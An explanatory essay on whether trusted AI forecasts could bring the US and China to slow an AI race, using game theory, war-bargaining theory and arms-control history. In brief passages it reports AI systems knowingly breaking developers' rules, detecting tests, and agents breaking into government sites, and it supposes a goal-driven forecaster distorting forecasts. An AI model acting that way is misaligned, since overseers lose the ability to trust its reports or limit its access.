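# Would shared AI forecasts and risk assessments bring rival states to agree?

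## What is proposed, and what has to go right

A shared AI forecast is a set of probabilities about the capabilities or dangers of artificial intelligence that two rival governments accept as the best available. The idea is part of the debate about the United States and China, which lead the world in AI and worry about falling behind each other. Its supporters hope that a shared view of the danger would lead both governments to slow, limit or pause the development of their most capable systems.

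Suppose an AI system used only for forecasting has a good record. Officials in Washington and Beijing separately ask it how likely a race between them is to end in loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop. Both get the answer 20%. Both governments had assumed a lower figure, so they now think the race is not worth the risk and agree to slow down. The researcher Carl Shulman discussed a version of this proposal, in which both countries trust the same model, on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

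Events have made the question less hypothetical. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that many now expect this within a decade and that a few think it has already happened. AI coding agents do a crucial share of the engineering behind new AI systems, which may be the start of a loop in which each generation speeds up the next. There is also evidence that AI systems have knowingly broken their developers' rules, and the most advanced ones can often tell when someone is testing them. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* describes break-ins by OpenAI's agents at an Australian government portal and several US government pages. Washington and Beijing have since begun to ask each other for information,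 though for something narrower than a forecast. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as expecting an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release.

Forecasting is an appealing job for early AI systems, meaning those built before any that far exceed human ability, partly because the job is limited. A forecaster takes a question and returns a number. It doesn't need control over weapons, money or networks, and people can score its answers, at least on questions that resolve soon. The job is also advisory. A government can ignore an answer it dislikes, so asking commits it to very little, and officials might consult such a system years before they would let one decide anything.

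The other attraction is that a shared forecast is meant to persuade both states to slow down together, so the proposal does not depend on one state acting alone. By contrast, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended in June 2024 that the United States compete fiercely, spend part of its lead on safety work, and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not start a preventive war in the meantime, and that Washington would still regard a safety regime as an important goal. A state could also pause by itself, but it would lose ground to any rival that carried on.

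### The four conditions

For the story to end in restraint, four things have to go right:

1. The forecast is accurate. Loss of control on a large scale has no past cases to count, so a good record on elections or inflation may say little about this question.
2. Both governments believe it. Each has to accept the number and also the system that produced it, which a company in the rival's country may have built.
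3. Believing it changes what each government prefers to do. A government can accept a figure of 20% and still want to race.
4. Those preferences lead to a joint decision. Two governments may both want to stop and still not manage it.

Unlike the other conditions, accuracy is not strictly necessary for an agreement. Two governments could agree on restraint because of a wrong forecast, as long as both believed it. But such an agreement would depend on luck, and the forecaster might lose credibility once the error was discovered. The remaining conditions must all hold for the forecast to produce an agreement. The last two are easy to confuse, but a simple calculation shows how they differ.

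### Two dilemmas

This example gives each state a score for every way the race could end. A state that wins safely gets 100 and a state that loses safely gets 0. If both race, they are evenly matched, so each can expect 50. If both hold back, each gets 60, because they keep some of the benefits of AI and save the resources that racing would take. Loss of control scores −200 for everybody, whoever caused it. The example also assumes that the danger is the same whether one state races or both do, and that it disappears if both hold back. The numbers are invented, and only how they rank the outcomes matters for the two dilemmas.

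Now suppose both governments believe that a race carries a 10% chance of loss of control. A state that races alone can expect 70 (90% of 100 minus 10% of 200). The same calculation gives each state 25 if both race, and −20 to a state that holds back while its rival races. Washington's score comes first in each cell of the table.

| Danger of 10% | Beijing holds back | Beijing races |
|---|---|---|
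| Washington holds back | 60, 60 | −20, 70 |
| Washington races | 70, −20 | 25, 25 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If Beijing holds back, Washington does better by racing (70 against 60). If Beijing races, Washington still does better by racing (25 against −20). Beijing faces the same choice, so both race and get 25, though each would have got 60 if both had held back. Promises do not help much, because each state would want to break its promise once the other had kept its own. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, meaning that neither state can make a promise it will still want to keep later.

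Then the forecast arrives, and both governments revise the danger to 20%. Nothing else changes.

| Danger of 20% | Beijing holds back | Beijing races |
|---|---|---|
| Washington holds back | 60, 60 | −40, 40 |
| Washington races | 40, −40 | 0, 0 |

The game is now a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. If Beijing holds back, Washington prefers to hold back too (a payoff of 60 against 40). It would race only if it feared that Beijing was racing (0 against −40). The game changes when the danger reaches just over 13%, where racing alone is worth no more than mutual restraint. This is the state's acceptable risk, the highest probability of disaster at which it would still race even if its rival held back.

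The forecast was accurate, both governments believed it, and it turned two states that wanted to race into two that would rather stop. They may still race. Suppose each thinks the other is as likely to race as to hold back. Holding back then has an expected payoff of 10, the average of 60 and −40, while racing has an expected payoff of 20, the average of 40 and 0. Both therefore race, so the first three conditions hold but the fourth fails. Each state can expect 0 instead of the 60 it could have had if both had held back, and they run a one-in-five risk of a disaster that both foresaw.

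Both governments accepted the 20% forecast of the technology's danger, but neither knew whether the other would hold back, and their choice depended on how likely that was. In this example, a state does better by holding back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. If the forecast danger rises to 30%, about 41% confidence is enough. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues more generally that the payoffs largely determine how much trust cooperation requires, and that a stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma.

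Researchers disagree about which of the two games the real race resembles. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma. They think the risks of war, loss of control and damage to a country's own political system are large enough that each state would rather not build superintelligence if its rival did not. But they also describe how a state that knows the risks could still build it. In their hypothetical example, the United States sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. It builds because it considers the result equally bad whether China then loses control or gains a decisive military advantage. A more accurate estimate of America's own risk of losing control would not change this decision unless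 the estimate rose above 20%, but better assurance that China would not build might.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model that allows for both a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game. Two states each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a fixed 15% chance of catastrophe if the racer wins. The main variable is how bad loss of control would be compared with the value of winning safely. The model's formulas give two thresholds when the states are evenly matched, the winner takes the whole prize, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build the technology. Both states race if the harm from losing control is below about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, a region that includes the prisoner's dilemma. Above about 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does. Between these thresholds, either a mutual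 pause or a mutual race can be stable, and which one occurs depends on trust.

The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and the exact boundaries depend on its assumptions. It treats the harm from losing control as one objective number that both states share, and leaves differing beliefs to later work. In effect, it assumes the two governments already agree about the danger, yet they still face a problem of trust across much of the range.

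### Facts, values and interests

Two governments that disagree about whether to slow down may disagree about the facts, such as how likely a harm is or how it would come about. If one government puts the danger at 10% and the other at 20%, at most one of them is right. There is plenty of room for such disputes. Roussel and colleagues note that median expert forecasts of human extinction from AI often lie around 5%, and they settle on 15% for a broader class of catastrophes, but warn that the surveys behind such figures are uncertain. In the example above, a 5% risk would favor racing and a 15% risk would favor restraint. A forecast that both sides accepted would settle this kind of dispute.

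A dispute over values is about how much risk to accept. If both governments put the risk of losing control at 20%, but one scores that outcome at −50 instead of −200, the highest risk that government will accept rises from 13% to about 27%, and it will race even against a rival that holds back. People have disagreed this way before. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, thought Nazi slavery preferable to any chance of "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite preference. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. A risk assessment cannot settle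 such a dispute, because it is a judgement of how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and what drives it, not of how much risk to accept.

A dispute over interests concerns who gains. Suppose both governments accept the 20% and score loss of control at −200, but a pause would freeze the present order, so mutual restraint is worth 90 to the leader and only 30 to the laggard. The leader would be glad to stop, but the laggard keeps going because it can expect 40 from racing alone. Roussel and colleagues find a similar pattern in part of their model, where the leader pauses and the laggard sees a small chance to overtake. The winner's advantage is how much better off the first state to build the decisive technology would be than its rival. It matters for the same reason, because the larger it is, the more a state gives up by letting the other build the technology first.

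In a real dispute, it can be hard to tell whether the parties disagree about the evidence or have conflicting interests. An official who calls a forecast exaggerated may doubt the evidence, or may accept it privately and dislike what it implies for his country's position. Bessent put the matter partly in terms of interests when he said of the United States and China that "our interests will not always coincide", as The Straits Times reported.

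Supporters of shared forecasts hold that ignorance and doubt about the danger do much to keep the race going, and that the forecasts would bring restraint. Some critics think the rivals differ over interests and acceptable risk more than over facts. Others think a credible forecast would speed up the race. Still others expect neither government to trust the forecaster.

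## The case that shared forecasts would bring restraint

Supporters argue that self-interest would lead to restraint, because leaders who want to keep power and keep their countries strong have good reason to avoid a disaster they can see coming. Governments still fail to avoid disasters, partly because leaders hear of the danger late, distrust whoever brings the news, or expect blame if they act and nothing happens. Forecasts that leaders trusted would weaken these obstacles. Supporters expect such forecasts to encourage restraint even when two rivals are racing towards the same disaster.

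### What trusted advisers might have changed in the pandemic

Shulman makes this case at length in his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, using COVID-19 as his example. He puts the damage at more than $10 trillion and asks what leaders would have done at each stage with AI advisers they trusted.

Experts knew before 2020 that pandemics on the scale of the 1918 influenza were likely to recur, and that coronaviruses were a big risk. Shulman estimates that the yearly odds alone justified spending as much as $100 billion a year on prevention. When the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan, local officials may have held back the news to avoid a panic that could have hurt their careers. With AI advisers, national leaders could have asked how likely the outbreak was to spread out of control and how badly it would damage the Communist Party, and Shulman thinks the answers would have led them to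 act. Local officials could have followed their own AI's advice and pointed to it if anyone later accused them of overreacting.

In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention botched its own test and kept others from testing in the meantime. Shulman imagines a president who learns from his adviser how that delay hurts his chances of re-election, and overrules the agency. He makes a similar argument about Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that paid to mass-produce vaccines before trials had finished. He thinks it should have had at least ten times the money, but politicians feared the embarrassment of buying a vaccine that failed. If everyone knew what a trusted AI had recommended, he says, "you look much worse to the voters when you go against the advice".

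Shared forecasts can change what leaders do without making them more altruistic, by showing them what a policy will do to things they already care about and giving them cover for choices that would otherwise be risky for them. Shulman also thinks people could check an AI adviser more thoroughly than a human one. Computer scientists on the left and the right could each train a model to predict events accurately, then use interpretability techniques, which examine a model's internal representations, to find out what it represents as true. If their models kept giving the same answers, people on both sides would have a reason to believe them. He compares this to geology, where scientists of every religion agree on the age of the dinosaurs although their creation stories conflict.

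His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objects that politics is about power. The Democrats were running against Donald Trump in 2020, so they might have asked their own advisers how to slow the vaccine down. Shulman replies that top leaders can have AI systems that their own allies have built or checked, and can change their own conduct without first convincing everybody else. He adds that sabotage by an opposition usually works only when voters blame the wrong party for the result. If honest AI advice about who was responsible led even 5% of voters to switch sides, sabotage could become a losing strategy.

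The second reply does not apply well to rival states, because Washington and Beijing have no common electorate that could punish whichever of them spoiled a good outcome for both. The first reply applies better, since each government could consult a system its own people had built. But the forecasts would then bring restraint only if each leader saw restraint as in his own interest, and his interests may favor racing.

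### Rivals, treaties and pauses

Shulman is more guarded about rival states than about domestic politics. He calls the ability of different parties to check that an AI is honest "a potentially absolutely critical linchpin". He expects checking to be fairly easy once the technology is mature, because each country can train its own AI adviser from textbook methods. It is harder before then, when one country is well ahead and the two are negotiating safety standards. The country that is behind cannot properly judge the leader's system, and the leader does not want to hand over the model that gives it bargaining power.

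Shulman suggests that the lagging state might use its weaker model to cross-examine the leader's stronger one under strict rules of evidence and catch any deception, since checking an argument is often easier than finding it. He thinks this could close the gap on some critical questions, though it would not be as good as a system both sides fully trusted.

He also worries about governments that deliberately manage information. A regime that trained AI systems to increase loyalty could mislead its own future leaders, who would come from the people those systems had shaped. His best guess is still that AI will greatly improve public knowledge, but he expects the effect to be either very good or very bad.

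Shulman is optimistic about forecasts but more guarded about pausing AI development. He did not support the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause, though he agreed with a later statement that AI poses a risk of extinction. He argues that a pause is worth most when AI is close to automating AI research, because two years instead of two months for safety work could then decide the outcome. He adds that the most cautious companies and countries would lose their influence if they paused early and voluntarily. He ranks an international deal on the pace of development as the best outcome, a coordinated race with a comfortable lead as second best, and a close race between companies as the worst. He finds a pause "much more suitable" if all the great powers are bound by it.

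Shulman expects the political momentum for such measures to come from "clear evidence" that AI has reached spectacular capabilities. Forecasts could prepare governments to act quickly when that evidence arrives, but he does not claim that a forecast alone would stop a race.

### A race that defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* gives a reason to think that an accurate picture of the race would favour restraint. Supporters of a race believe that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. The paper argues that anyone who believes these things should also believe that the race is extremely dangerous.

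A race to build a dominant AI system could lead to war. To dominate a nuclear power, the system would have to undermine that state's ability to retaliate. A rival that saw this coming would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. It might hold back because it did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race. It might not know about the project, but something that large would be hard to hide. Or it might think it could still win, which implies a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

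If AI could give one state a decisive advantage, loss of control is also more likely. Rivals could keep up or interfere if AI improved gradually, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in capability. That would leave the least time to develop ways of controlling the system, and a system able to defeat any army would also threaten the state that built it. Even a system that stayed under control would give the few people in charge of it an enormous advantage over the rest of their country. An American project meant to protect democracy from China could therefore end democracy in the United States.

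Katzke and Futerman conclude that the task is to create "mutual understanding of the dangers". A shared forecast could help by convincing both governments of the danger and letting each see that the other was convinced.

Katzke and Futerman show that the dangers rise with the prize, but they take no position on how likely loss of control is. For the argument to bring restraint, a forecast would have to put that probability above the risk each government is willing to accept. The argument also has less force against officials who want a general lead in technology and do not expect a sudden decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman say that such a lead need not involve a race to superintelligence.

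### Building a forecaster without goals

Researchers have also proposed ways of making the adviser itself more trustworthy. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues described a "Scientist AI". It would only explain and predict, whereas the agents that most leading companies are building pursue goals by acting in the world. One part, a world model, would produce theories to explain the available data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Because the system would weigh many competing theories, its answers should be less confident where the evidence supports more than one.

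Bengio and his colleagues want such a system to speed up research and to act as a check on AI agents, by estimating whether a proposed action would cause harm. Their design also suits advising rival states. An AI agent with its own aims might distort a forecast to bring about the result it preferred, for instance by playing down the danger of building more powerful agents. A system without aims would have no motive to do this, but its owner might, and a Chinese official would want to know who had chosen the data and who could alter the answers. The proposal is still a research programme, and nobody has yet shown that such a system can match the best agents.

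Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats forecasting as one of several tools that could work together. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests that AI systems with strong track records could "align expectations between parties" if people trusted them enough. Automated negotiators could search a large range of possible deals while keeping each side's secrets confidential. AI inspectors could check compliance without leaking what they saw, which would help in a trust dilemma. Forecasting would help meet the first three of the four conditions, and the other tools would help meet the fourth.

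Forethought argues that even a few months' head start could matter if it meant that useful forecasting and negotiation tools arrived before the dangerous systems they were meant to help manage. Developers can start collecting training data or designing tests of forecasting skill without anyone's agreement, whereas delaying dangerous systems may require consensus. Forethought also warns that coordination tools could help small groups seize power or help states make credible threats. In its *ai for civilizational sanity*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar discuss whether such tools would favour healthy cooperation or collusion.

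### Why shared evidence should produce agreement

A theorem from 1976 helps explain why people expect a shared forecast to end disputes about the facts. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, the game theorist Robert Aumann considered two people with a common prior, meaning they would assign the same probabilities to everything if they had the same information. Each then learns something the other does not know. Aumann proved that if their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

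In a hypothetical example, Washington and Beijing both start with a 10% estimate that AI systems of a certain kind will escape control. Each secretly runs a separate test, which gives an alarming result 75% of the time if the danger is real and 25% of the time if it is not. Washington's test is alarming, so it raises its estimate to 25%. Beijing's is reassuring, so it lowers its estimate to just under 4%. When they announce these figures, each can work out what the other's test showed. The two results cancel out, and both governments return to 10%. If both tests had been alarming, each government would have announced 25% and then raised its estimate to 50% after hearing the other's.

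Real governments break the theorem's assumptions in several ways. They may not share a prior. If Beijing had started at 1%, then after the two results cancelled out, Washington would be at 10% and Beijing at 1%, despite having the same evidence. They may also be dishonest. If Beijing suspects that Washington would announce 25% regardless of its test result to get China to slow down, Beijing learns nothing from the announcement and stays below 4%. And each government is made up of ministries that hold different information and often want different things, so it doesn't reason like one careful person.

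A trusted AI forecaster could solve some of these problems. If both governments accepted how it weighed evidence, they would no longer need to start from the same prior, and they could give it secret test results that they would never show each other. But if each government consulted the forecaster privately, both might see the same 20% estimate without knowing that the other had seen it. They would need to receive the estimate together, or at least in a way that neither could deny. Even then, the theorem covers only disputes over facts, not those over values or interests.

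A related idea is that mutual optimism leads to war. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength and each expects to do well. In August 1914, governments on both sides hoped to win a short war. If they had agreed on the likely result, at least one of them would have had more reason to settle. James Fearon later included private information about relative strength in a broader theory of why states fight.

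The same error could keep an AI race going. In the earlier example with a 10% danger, two evenly matched states could each expect 25 from a mutual race and 60 from mutual restraint. But suppose each government thinks it has a 90% chance of beating the other. Each then expects 61 from racing, so neither would want an agreement even if it were certain that the other would comply. They cannot both be right, because their chances add up to 180%. If a shared forecast convinced both that the race was even, each would again expect 25 from racing and would prefer an agreement, though at a danger of 10% each would still be tempted to break it.

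How well a shared forecast restrains overconfident governments depends on why they are overconfident. In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay used reasoning close to Aumann's to show that fully rational states with a common prior would not go to war out of mutual optimism alone if either could avoid war by settling. Each would take its rival's willingness to fight as a sign that the rival had favorable private information. Overconfidence that survives this reasoning probably comes from something other than missing information, such as national pride or wishful thinking, which may also lead leaders to dismiss the forecast.

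### How a belief about missile defence reached Moscow

Supporters of shared forecasts can point to cases, such as the protection of the ozone layer, in which expert ideas seem to have changed what governments wanted. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, called the groups behind such ideas epistemic communities, which he defined as networks of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a practical aim. Governments facing an unfamiliar problem may not know what their interests are, so they ask experts. If experts with the same beliefs advise several governments, those governments may come to define their interests in compatible ways.

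Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, applied this idea to nuclear weapons. His case resembles AI in that no two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to rely on theories and models. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, American scientists and strategists developed the theory that defending cities against missiles could make both superpowers less safe. If one side could shoot down incoming missiles, the other would fear losing its ability to retaliate, so it would build more missiles to get through the defenses and might be tempted to strike first in a crisis.

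When President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Kosygin rejected it, seeing nothing wrong with protecting one's own people. But American experts had been discussing the theory with Soviet scientists for years, at the Pugwash conferences and in smaller private meetings, and US officials brought it into the formal negotiations. In May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors per site. Adler credits the American experts with a key role in creating the shared understanding behind the treaty.

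A simpler explanation is that both sides gained from the deal. Multiple warheads were making it cheaper to overwhelm a defence than to build one. The US Senate came within one vote of blocking the American system in 1969. Moscow had a limited system and good reason to fear that superior American electronics would produce a better one. The timing also fits. Kosygin dismissed limits in 1967, when only the Soviet Union was building a defence, and his government accepted them after the United States had begun building one too.

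The two explanations are hard to separate, because what a government expected to gain from a treaty depended partly on whether it accepted the theory. A government that thought defences would work had little reason to give them up. The experts' ideas may have helped Moscow see what it stood to gain, but the case is much weaker evidence that a shared belief could have produced a treaty if one side had expected to lose from it.

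The case also suggests that a probability alone might not be enough. The Soviet experts heard an explanation of how one side's defences would lead the other to respond, which they could examine and repeat to their own leaders in their own terms. Haas argues more generally that governments want such experts to explain how a process works and what different actions would lead to, rather than guess how likely a particular event is. An AI forecaster that returned only "20%" would give governments little of what they want from experts.

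Haas also says that the distribution of power limits what experts can achieve. He cites G. John Ikenberry's study of British and American economists after the Second World War, which found that experts could agree only on matters far from the main political fights. American and Russian scientists had a similar experience in the 1990s, when their networks supported joint work on nuclear security and arms control. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a thesis on those networks, reports that many of the programmes eventually faltered and that observers have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests.

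## The case that rivals differ over interests and acceptable risk

National interests limited what American and Russian scientists achieved together in the 1990s, and some people expect such interests to also limit what shared AI forecasts can achieve. They think two governments could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether to stop developing it, because they have different things to gain and lose and will accept different levels of risk.

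### Why states fight even when they know the odds

The best-known theory behind this view comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. War is costly, so both sides would do better to agree at the start on whatever they would end up with after fighting. Suppose two states want to divide $100. Either can start a war, which would cost each of them $20 and give each an even chance of taking the whole $100. War is then worth $30 to each state, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon showed that such deals exist under very broad conditions, and asked what could stop rational governments from reaching one.

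One obstacle is that each state has private information about its own strength and resolve, which it may hide or misrepresent to get a better deal. In early 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. The Japanese knew far more about both armies, but they couldn't use that knowledge to make Russia compromise. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims, and revealing the plan of attack might have ruined it.

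A commitment problem can cause a war even if neither side has any secrets. Suppose the two states will divide the $100 next year, when one of them will have a 90% chance of winning a war, up from 50% today. The declining state could fight now for an expected $30. To avoid that, the rising state would promise it $40 next year. But by then the declining state would expect to lose $10 by fighting, so the rising state could break its promise and offer almost nothing. Both states can foresee this, so the declining state attacks now, while its chances are still even. In Fearon's model of such preventive wars, the two states fight partly because they agree about the balance of power.

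Fearon's remaining obstacle is a prize that the states cannot divide, such as the Spanish throne, which France and Prussia went to war over in 1870. He found this explanation less convincing, because states can usually compensate the loser with money or concessions elsewhere. Powell (2006) argued that indivisible prizes are a kind of commitment problem. Two states could draw lots for a throne, but the loser might fight for it anyway.

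An AI race could involve all of these obstacles. A shared forecast directly addresses only private information, and only part of it. Even if both governments gave the forecaster their secret test results, neither would know how much danger the other was willing to accept, because only a few leaders know that and they have reasons to hide it. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned that his country would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect in Berlin.

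A forecast could not make promises binding either. Suppose Washington offered Beijing a share of the benefits of superintelligence if Beijing stayed out of the race. Once Washington had a decisive military advantage, Beijing could not force it to keep that promise. The advantage itself would be hard to divide, since two states cannot both dominate each other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state develops superintelligence and treats commitment problems as a bigger cause of war than private information.

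### Who comes out ahead

Realist scholars of international relations, such as Kenneth Waltz, argue that insecure states care about relative gains. Such states ask not only whether both sides will gain from a deal but also which will gain more, because that side may later use its new strength against the other. Public arguments about AI often take this form. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wants policies that speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals.

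Concern for relative gains can undo the effect of a shared forecast. In the earlier example with a 20% danger, each state got 60 from mutual restraint and 40 from racing alone, so both preferred to stop if the other did. Now suppose each government subtracts half of its rival's score from its own whenever disaster is avoided, and still scores a disaster at −200. Mutual restraint falls from 60 to 30, because the rival also benefits from it. Racing alone is still worth 40, because a beaten rival scores zero, which leaves nothing to subtract. Each state would again race whatever the other did, even though both believed the same forecast.

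This argument is weaker if neither state could do much with a lead. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure protecting a nuclear arsenal. If he is right, falling behind would be unpleasant but survivable, and a government could care more about its own gains than about its rival's. If he is wrong, the race resembles another of his examples, in which two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings often help people cooperate because cheaters can expect to be punished later, but they do not help the gunslingers, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate.

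Leaders' interests may also differ from their countries'. Fearon set aside wars in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, though he considered such causes very important in practice. An AI race could similarly let a president take credit for an economic boom before the next election, while most of the danger came after he had left office. If he paused instead, voters would notice the lost jobs and falling share prices, but not the disaster he might have prevented. Shulman hopes that trusted advice would give leaders political cover, but that would help only those who already wanted to stop.

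Environmental treaties offer some support for this view. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributes America's support for the Montreal Protocol on ozone and its rejection of the Kyoto Protocol on climate largely to each treaty's expected costs and benefits for the country.

### The highest danger each state will accept

A simple rule shows how two states can believe the same forecast and choose differently. Call the danger p, the value of winning safely V, the value of holding back N, and the loss in a disaster L. A state that races gets V with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so racing is worth (1 − p)V − pL. It should race if that is more than N, which means that

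p < (V − N) / (V + L).

The right-hand side is the state's acceptable risk. It rises if winning becomes more valuable or holding back becomes more painful, and falls if the disaster becomes worse.

Suppose two governments both score a safe win at 1 and a disaster at −20. The first expects to lose nothing by holding back, so N is 0 and it stops if the chance of disaster is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. The second expects holding back to leave it subordinate to its rival, which it scores at −3, so its limit is 4/21, or about 19%. If a shared forecast puts the chance of disaster at 10%, the first government wants to stop and the second wants to race. They agree about the technology and about how bad a disaster would be, and neither has made a mistake.

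The table gives the limit for other values of N, with V and L unchanged.

| What the state expects if it holds back | N | Acceptable risk | Choice at a danger of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 0 | 4.8% | Hold back |
| A modest loss | −1 | 9.5% | Hold back |
| Subordination | −3 | 19% | Race |
| The end of its political system | −10 | 52% | Race |
| Something as bad as the disaster | −20 | 100% | Race |

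The numbers are invented, but officials can disagree about N for understandable reasons. A pause that kept both countries in their current positions would suit the leading country better than the one behind. A Chinese official who suspects that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back will give a pause a low score even if he accepts every figure in the forecast.

The rule simplifies a real decision. It assumes that a state that races will win unless disaster strikes, and unlike formal models of races, it leaves out how each state responds to the other. A real government would also struggle to put a number on subordination. But the rule separates p, which a forecaster can estimate, from V, N and L, which depend largely on what a government wants and fears.

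### What would close the gap

In the example with a 10% danger, the second government would stop if it lost less than 1.1 by holding back, instead of 3. Its rival could reduce that loss by offering security guarantees, access to advanced AI systems, or a share of the profits. Sharing would also make winning less valuable. If a deal reduced the value of a safe win to 0.5 and the loss from holding back to 1, the highest danger the second government would accept would fall from 19% to about 7%, and it would stop.

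A forecast can help only if a government has misjudged what will happen to it. If Beijing feared that American superintelligence would make China's nuclear weapons useless, and a trusted forecast showed that this was very unlikely, Beijing might be more willing to hold back. But if the fear were justified, an accurate forecast would confirm it. Beijing would then need something that changed its situation, such as a promise it could rely on.

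In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They want to prevent a rival from starting a war before America gets such AI. A believable promise might also persuade a rival that it could safely hold back in the AI race.

They find that ordinary promises are weak. A president could publicly pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty, and breaking the pledge would damage America's reputation. But an aggressive government might make the same pledge, wait until it had overwhelming power, and decide its reputation no longer mattered. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Even a sincere government could change its mind once it had that much power, or lose office to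 one with different aims.

Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make it difficult or impossible for America to threaten its rivals' survival afterwards. These limit what America can do, so rivals need not trust its intentions as much. But some of the more effective mechanisms depend on technology that does not exist yet. They conclude that credible reassurance would be very hard if everyone were certain that America alone would get the new capabilities. It would be easier if rivals doubted that a decisive advantage was possible, or that America was about to gain one, because they would need less reassurance.

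A forecast could therefore help the states agree by removing a rival's exaggerated fear of American AI, or make agreement harder by removing the doubts that had made an American promise acceptable to the rival.

### Who set the limit for the first atomic bomb

In 1942 a small group of physicists considered whether an atomic bomb might destroy the world. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told the story in an interview that John Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Edward Teller asked whether the bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release enough energy to set off more fusion. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe studied the reaction and found it "just incredibly unlikely", and Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed with him. A later report by Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd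 Marvin found no danger even if the bomb was much hotter than expected, because the burning air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it.

Compton became famous for setting a limit on the risk, but the evidence for that limit is poor. It comes from an article by the novelist Pearl Buck in a Sunday newspaper supplement in 1959, fourteen years after the first test. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Buck reported that Compton would proceed only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. Horgan writes that, in the same article, Compton approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million. That figure is an estimate rather than a limit, and it is about a ninth as large.

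Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that Compton had never seen the calculations. He also said there was no such probability, because ignition was "simply impossible". Time reported that he had been less definite before a Senate committee, calling ignition extremely unlikely. According to Nautilus, many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place.

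If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, he was very cautious, since by the rule above he must have considered the disaster more than 300,000 times as bad as giving up the bomb. He would also have been choosing for people who had no say, including anyone in a neutral country who gained nothing from the bomb and so had no reason to accept even that much risk. Few people outside the project knew about the question until Buck's article appeared, and the physicists' report stayed secret until 1973.

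Germany's leaders worried about something similar. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote that he had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a nuclear chain reaction would definitely stop, and got no clear answer. Hitler disliked the idea of ruling a burning planet, but also joked about it. Nautilus reports that Germany never fully pursued a bomb because its scientists doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war, not because of this danger.

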